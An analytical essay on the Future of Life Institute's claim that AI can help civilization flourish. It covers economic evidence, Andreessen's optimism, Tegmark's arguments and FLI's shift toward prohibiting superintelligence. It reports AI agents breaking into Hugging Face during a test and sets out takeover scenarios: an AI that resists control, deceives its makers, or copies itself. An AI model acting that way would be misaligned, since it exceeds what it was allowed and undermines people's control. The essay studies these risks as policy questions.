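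Many young mathematicians don't feel they are flourishing. Three MIT researchers surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October, almost all before the release of the 700 solutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*). The researchers call the survey an "informal temperature check". It spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Some of those who said they were less likely to stay may also still do so.

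In the written answers, one respondent said they had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs by AI. They thought the results were nice and good for a CV, but were "not proud of them". AI had amplified this person's output but replaced the part of the work that gave them pride. Another respondent thought it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, because the field would need more people to keep up with it.

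Older and younger mathematicians whom a reporter interviewed in Philadelphia were more hopeful, and many expected AI to complement human talent, at least in the near future (Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). The MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof treats the outcome partly as a choice. He advises beginners to use AI "in order to know more mathematics" and to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with it (Etingof 2026). A student who takes this advice becomes a better mathematician instead of just publishing more by copying out proofs without understanding them.

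The effects on the wider economy are much smaller so far. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centers has raised output by about 0.3%. The figure is low because most of the investment is spent on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

But these estimates measure spending on AI, not what AI does. Building data centers would have given the economy a similar boost even if nobody had ever switched them on. Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better test, and Furman calls the signs of improvement there "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found only small effects, and attributed the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that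 predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the mathematical results of August, September and October.

In July Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) that he expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, rather than the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5% growth, 28 years at 2.5%, and just over seven years at 10%. The growth Furman expects would be a big improvement over a lifetime, but it would fall well short of flourishing "like never before".

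AI may have affected the economy less than mathematics because most of the economy depends on things other than thinking. It could also be that firms need more time to adopt it. Furman told Yicai that most firms haven't used AI on a large scale, and that some have become less productive while their staff learn to use it. Perhaps a tenth have already made large gains. If the others catch up, productivity will rise even without better AI, so the small effect so far doesn't show that more intelligence would bring no further gains.

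### Andreessen's version without the condition

Andreessen reaches a far more confident conclusion than Tegmark from nearly the same premise. He calls human intelligence "the lever that we have used for millennia" to create the modern world, and says AI can augment it and so improve everything we care about. He also cites research linking higher intelligence in individuals to better health, income, job status and many other outcomes. That research applies only partly to whole societies. One person can be healthier without making anyone else worse off, but job status depends partly on rank, and AI can't raise everyone's rank at once.

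Andreessen's condition for this flourishing is "if we let it", rather than Tegmark's "as long as we manage to keep the technology beneficial". He considers developing AI a moral obligation and worries that frightened people will obstruct it. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no more desires than a toaster because evolution never made it fight for survival.

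This is a poor answer to Tegmark. A chess program doesn't desire victory as a person does, yet it beats nearly everyone. A machine is intelligent in Tegmark's sense if it is good at accomplishing goals, and it could do great harm if somebody gave it the wrong ones. The two sides disagree about whether people will keep control, so Andreessen can't assume it. Jacobs points out that chatbots have invented court rulings, though nobody designed them to.

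Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that danger was close. Both questions are fair, and people who want to restrict AI should be able to answer the second. But his forecast that AI will save the world is no easier to test in advance, and governments rightly take precautions against nuclear war without first testing how harmful one would be.

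His remaining argument is about the motives of people who campaign for AI regulation. He compares them to the supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s, who included sincere "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" who profited from the ban. In his view, AI companies that want regulation to keep out competitors are today's bootleggers, and many of the sincere believers belong to something like an apocalypse cult. Some companies may well have such motives, but that doesn't make the danger less real. Andreessen's own firm also invests in AI. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, still complains that Andreessen calls people names instead of addressing the question.

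Andreessen does accept one risk, which is also the mirror argument's point, that AI will "make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He answers that the law already forbids nearly all of those things, and that the police, the military and other defenders can use AI too. That may be enough against fraud, where society can absorb some losses while the defenders catch up. It is less reassuring about an engineered pandemic, because any prosecution would come after people had died.

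He also fears that China will use AI to control its population and spread that system abroad, so he wants the United States and its allies to win the AI race. His optimism therefore depends on the defenders keeping up and on those countries leading. He differs from Tegmark mainly in thinking that the danger lies entirely in who uses AI, and that the remedy is to build it faster.

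## What keeping the technology beneficial has meant to FLI

The last clause of Tegmark's sentence makes the good outcome depend on what people choose to do. The word "manage" implies that keeping the technology beneficial takes effort and that people could fail.

The clause also helps FLI's reputation. People can easily mistake an organization that warns of human extinction for an enemy of technology. Tegmark opens with what we love about civilization and promises more of it before hinting at danger, so FLI can present its warning as advice on how to get the benefits.

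The mathematician I. J. Good made a similar promise with a similar condition in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at all intellectual work, and called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Tegmark's condition puts the burden on people rather than on the machine's character. Good's condition also oddly implies that people would learn how to control the machine only after building it, and from the machine itself, which might mislead them if it weren't docile.

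FLI's page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with Tegmark's sentence, cites Good for the idea that designing smarter AI is itself a cognitive task, so an AI might keep improving itself. The page leaves out Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. FLI's own condition is stricter about timing, because it requires people to align the AI's goals with theirs *before* it becomes superintelligent.

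### The wisdom race

FLI's position on that page is that the growing power of technology is in a race with wisdom, and that civilization will flourish if wisdom wins. For AI, it considers the best way to win "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter", by supporting safety research.

In principle, either speeding up safety research or delaying superintelligence would help. Suppose the necessary research will take 20 years at its present pace. If superintelligence is 30 years away, researchers will finish in time. If it is ten years away, they must work twice as fast, or somebody must delay superintelligence by ten years. If it is five years away, they must work four times as fast, which money alone may not achieve because some research has to wait for earlier results.

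FLI's advice made the most sense while superintelligence seemed distant. The AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 gave a median guess of 2045 for human-level AI. FLI also said that most people who worried about superhuman AI thought it was at least decades away.

Safety research was also cheap. FLI compared a modest investment in it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. The comparison doesn't justify a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would cost far more. If a ban cost a thousand times as much as research and removed the same danger, the danger would have to be a thousand times as likely for the ban to be worthwhile. Anyone who wants a ban has to argue that the danger is considerable, or that research alone won't remove it in time.

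Tegmark defended the first answer at length in his 2018 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He said that he loved technology and expected an inspiring future if people won the "wisdom race", but called this "a big if". With earlier technology, he said, people had learned from their mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire, and the traffic light, seat belt and airbag after the car. He considered learning from mistakes "a lousy strategy" for nuclear weapons and AGI, because people might get only one chance.

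Some people had told Tegmark that talking about what could go wrong with AI was "Luddite scaremongering". He replied that at MIT they call it "safety engineering". Before Apollo 11, he said, NASA systematically thought through everything that could go wrong when people sit on top of explosive fuel tanks, and nobody would call that scaremongering.

The comparison with Apollo 11 is a good answer to the suspicion that anyone who talks about disasters must be against technology. The engineers who listed the ways the mission could fail wanted it to reach the moon. But the comparison doesn't show that AGI is dangerous. NASA knew that rocket fuel explodes, while in 2018 nobody had built an AGI. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with FLI's policy of not impeding the technology, because a safety engineer who finds a serious fault before a launch postpones it.

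Tegmark used the West African black rhino to explain the danger. People drove it to extinction because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other goals, not because they hated them. He argued that to avoid the same fate, people need to make machines understand, adopt and retain human goals. An AI could fail at any of these. It might fully understand human goals without adopting them, or adopt them and then lose them as it changed. The analogy is imperfect because people can at least try to choose an AI's goals, whereas rhinos had no part in designing people.

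Even in 2018 Tegmark favored one ban, on lethal autonomous weapons. He credited the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which scientists had campaigned for, with making biology and chemistry more likely to produce cures than new ways of killing people. By his account, prohibiting part of a technology can help keep the rest beneficial. But he called giving up on advanced technology altogether "suicide from a cosmic perspective", since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity. The future he liked best had an AGI whose values matched human values.

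### From funding research to a prohibition

In March 2023, FLI departed from its own advice by publishing an open letter that asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Even a brief pause impedes the technology. The letter still said that a flourishing future with AI was possible.

Two years later Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's executive director, went further in an essay called *Keep the Future Human*. In November 2025 FLI's home page described the essay's subject as why and how to "close the gates to AGI and superintelligence", and what to build instead. Tegmark had hoped in 2018 for a friendly AGI, but Aguirre did not want AGI to be built.

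The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has a narrower target. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The demand doesn't mention AGI, so someone who disagreed with Aguirre about AGI could still sign.

The statement reverses the burden of proof. FLI's first answer let developers carry on while safety researchers tried to keep up, but under the prohibition developers must wait until scientists agree that it is safe. Even then the public could refuse, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, such as not wanting to lose work to machines.

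More than 50,000 people had signed by November 20, 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. By July 26, 2026, the count was 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most people signed in roughly the first month.

FLI still promises benefits from AI. The text that introduces the statement begins with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, FLI offers the prospect of a "pro-human AI renaissance" that would foster human flourishing. On the older page, FLI said superintelligence might bring some of the benefits, but in 2025 it expected them from tools and mentioned superintelligence only as a danger.

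*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) rejects a "race to replace" humans, first as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. It calls for controllable tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". Tegmark's statement also uses the verb "amplify", and the worry about replacement goes back to FLI's early page on AI.

FLI released the declaration on March 4, 2026. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) describes it as the work of a coalition that held several workshops and ratified the text in New Orleans. By December 5, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice.

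The declaration's 33 principles give "beneficial" a much more definite meaning than Tegmark's sentence does. One repeats the prohibition on superintelligence. Others would:

- require an off-switch for powerful systems
- forbid designs that let an AI improve itself autonomously
- make companies test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts
- impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

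A system could pass every technical test of alignment and still violate the declaration, for example by concentrating wealth in a few companies or by making its users dependent on it.

The coalition doesn't agree on everything. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of unions, supports the spirit of the declaration but added its own statement. The institute objects to treating AI adoption as inevitable and wants workers to help decide when and how companies develop the technology.

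On August 24, 2026, a box on the Future of Life Institute's *Our mission* page stated that FLI opposes "developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity" and favors AI built to solve real problems. FLI never revised its explainer page to match, and a week later that page still carried the advice not to impede the technology. Both texts are compatible with Tegmark's sentence, because it doesn't specify what keeping AI beneficial requires.

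Much of the change probably came from FLI's shrinking estimate of the time left. In 2015, when FLI recommended only faster research, it thought superintelligence was likely decades away. In the 2025 statement, it pointed out that leading companies aimed to build superintelligence within the coming decade. If there is that little time, faster research may not be enough, and slowing the technology becomes the obvious alternative. FLI's 2015 advice depended on a forecast, so the change doesn't mean the advice was wrong at the time.

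### Tegmark and FLI since September 2026

Aguirre is now FLI's president and chief executive. Tegmark is founder and chair, according to its home page, though the explainer page still lists him as president. The home page's slogan in December was "Fighting for a human future".

In late September world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations, after AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test by OpenAI. Twenty-two countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for a slower pace but wanted every country to act at once. He asked for four measures:

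1. Companies would need a license, and would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it.
2. Companies would be liable for harm, and executives would face criminal liability if the harm was significant.
3. Developers would halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.
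4. Countries would shut companies out of their markets if they couldn't meet basic safety requirements.

Aguirre still promised "controllable AI tools" that would drive scientific discovery and cure diseases, but he added that this is "not our current trajectory". In 2018 Tegmark had described a choice that still lay ahead, whereas in 2026 Aguirre thought the companies had already chosen badly and lost control of their products.

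Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, made the same argument in *Statement* after the November midterm elections. He wrote that AI companies could build tools that "support human flourishing" but instead sell companions for children and replacements for workers. He read the election results as a demand for regulation. He may be partly right, but people choose a candidate for many reasons, so an election is a poor measure of what they think about AI.

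Tegmark made a more fundamental point in October, when he told the science communicator Brian Keating that people should think of superintelligence as a new species and not just a tool, because it could preserve and copy itself. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, also includes his example of how a conflict might start without hatred, as with the rhinos. Robots decide to cover California with data centers, and residents try to stop the robots from demolishing their homes. The robots treat the residents as an obstacle and justify what they do next as self-defense.

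Tegmark also asked why people should agree to stop being in charge of the Earth. A tool can amplify human intelligence, but a separate species with its own goals would not, just as people don't amplify the intelligence of horses. If superintelligence is a new species, the hopeful part of Tegmark's statement doesn't apply to it, and he can oppose superintelligence while still believing the statement.

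### What FLI's polls can show

In the TED talk, Tegmark said that FLI had recently polled people about the future of AI. He was struck that most of them wanted humanity to build superintelligence. They disagreed much more about who or what should be in charge afterward, and some preferred machines alone. He did not give the sample size or the wording of the question.

FLI's later polls seem to show the opposite. Its polling for the 2025 statement found 64% in agreement and 5% in favor of the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely US voters chose between opposing statements on February 19–20, 2026. Of these voters, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI, and 10%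 weren't sure. The poll also found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe.

These numbers don't show that the public changed its mind. Someone can want superintelligence eventually and also want it banned until it is safe, so the same person could have been in the majority in both polls. The likely American voters in the later poll may also differ from the people who answered the earlier one.

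The answer options in the 2026 poll matter more than its sample size. With about 1,000 people, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But a voter who wanted moderate rules and no bans had to choose between "strong oversight and limits", "lightly regulated" and "not sure". Many such voters probably chose the first, so the 80% does not measure support for FLI's program. The 69% is better evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence, though the wording "until proven safe" makes a ban harder to oppose.

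Such polls also can't show whether FLI's pairing of benefits with risks persuades anyone. Testing that would take an experiment in which some people read the full sentence, others read only the warning, and both groups answer the same questions. Reading about the benefits might make people more willing to listen to the warning, or it might make them want AI sooner.

### Objections from both sides

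Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the harms of existing AI, criticized the 2023 letter for feeding hype and distracting from those harms. Tegmark's sentence could also be criticized for feeding hype, because its promise and its warning both assume that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, and a company that sells AI might quote either one to promote its products.

A similar complaint, aimed at technology leaders rather than FLI, appeared in November 2026 in *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio discussed how stories of all-powerful AI, and the rules companies propose in response, make it harder to deal with the damage generative AI does now. According to the show's notes, companies' poor management of their systems is to blame for recent incidents.

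The charge of distraction fits FLI's current program less well than it fits the 2023 letter. The declaration covers children's safety, privacy, addiction and liability for defects, all of which matter even if superintelligence never arrives. FLI and its critics still disagree about incidents like the Hugging Face hack. Aguirre takes them as proof that companies can't control their systems, while the podcast's notes point to ordinary carelessness. Both could be true, and making companies pay for the harm would be sensible either way. The charge of hype is harder to dismiss, because FLI needs people to believe that superintelligence is possible and perhaps near. But a warning is hype only if it exaggerates, and AI agents did break into another company's systems.

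Opponents of a ban complain instead that it could delay cures. Amodei's forecast of rapid progress in biology depends on AI close to what the 2025 statement would prohibit, so if he is right, a ban could mean that people die who might have lived. FLI answers that controllable tools can find cures too. They probably can, but perhaps not as fast, and FLI's promise of "unprecedented health" sounds too easy if it ignores that possible delay. Tegmark's old warning about asteroids is a weaker argument against a ban, because such disasters are so rare that waiting a few more decades for the technology would hardly change the risk.

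Even executives who favor a slowdown want less than FLI does. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, reports that Amodei wants governments to coordinate and outside evaluators to have employee-like access to AI companies. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, supports "pacing," by which he does not mean stopping. He concedes that safety measures have significant costs but considers them worthwhile. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown.

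A ban would also be hard to enforce. Amodei acknowledges how difficult it would be to get China to cooperate, and President Trump told the United Nations that he rejects any international scheme to govern AI. A country that banned superintelligence on its own would give up the benefits and could still suffer the consequences if someone else built it. Aguirre's proposal to exclude unsafe companies from national markets would partly help, because it would give even a country with no AI industry some influence over foreign companies, but it wouldn't stop a government from building AI for its own use.

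Regulators would also have to know when to step in. Waiting for a finished superintelligence might be too late. Aguirre's proposed halt to recursive self-improvement would apply earlier, because it targets a way of developing AI. But AI can help with AI research a little or a lot, from correcting a line of code to designing the next model. OpenAI itself has called for "shared measures" of progress toward recursive self-improvement, and without them a regulator would have trouble telling a company that it had gone too far.
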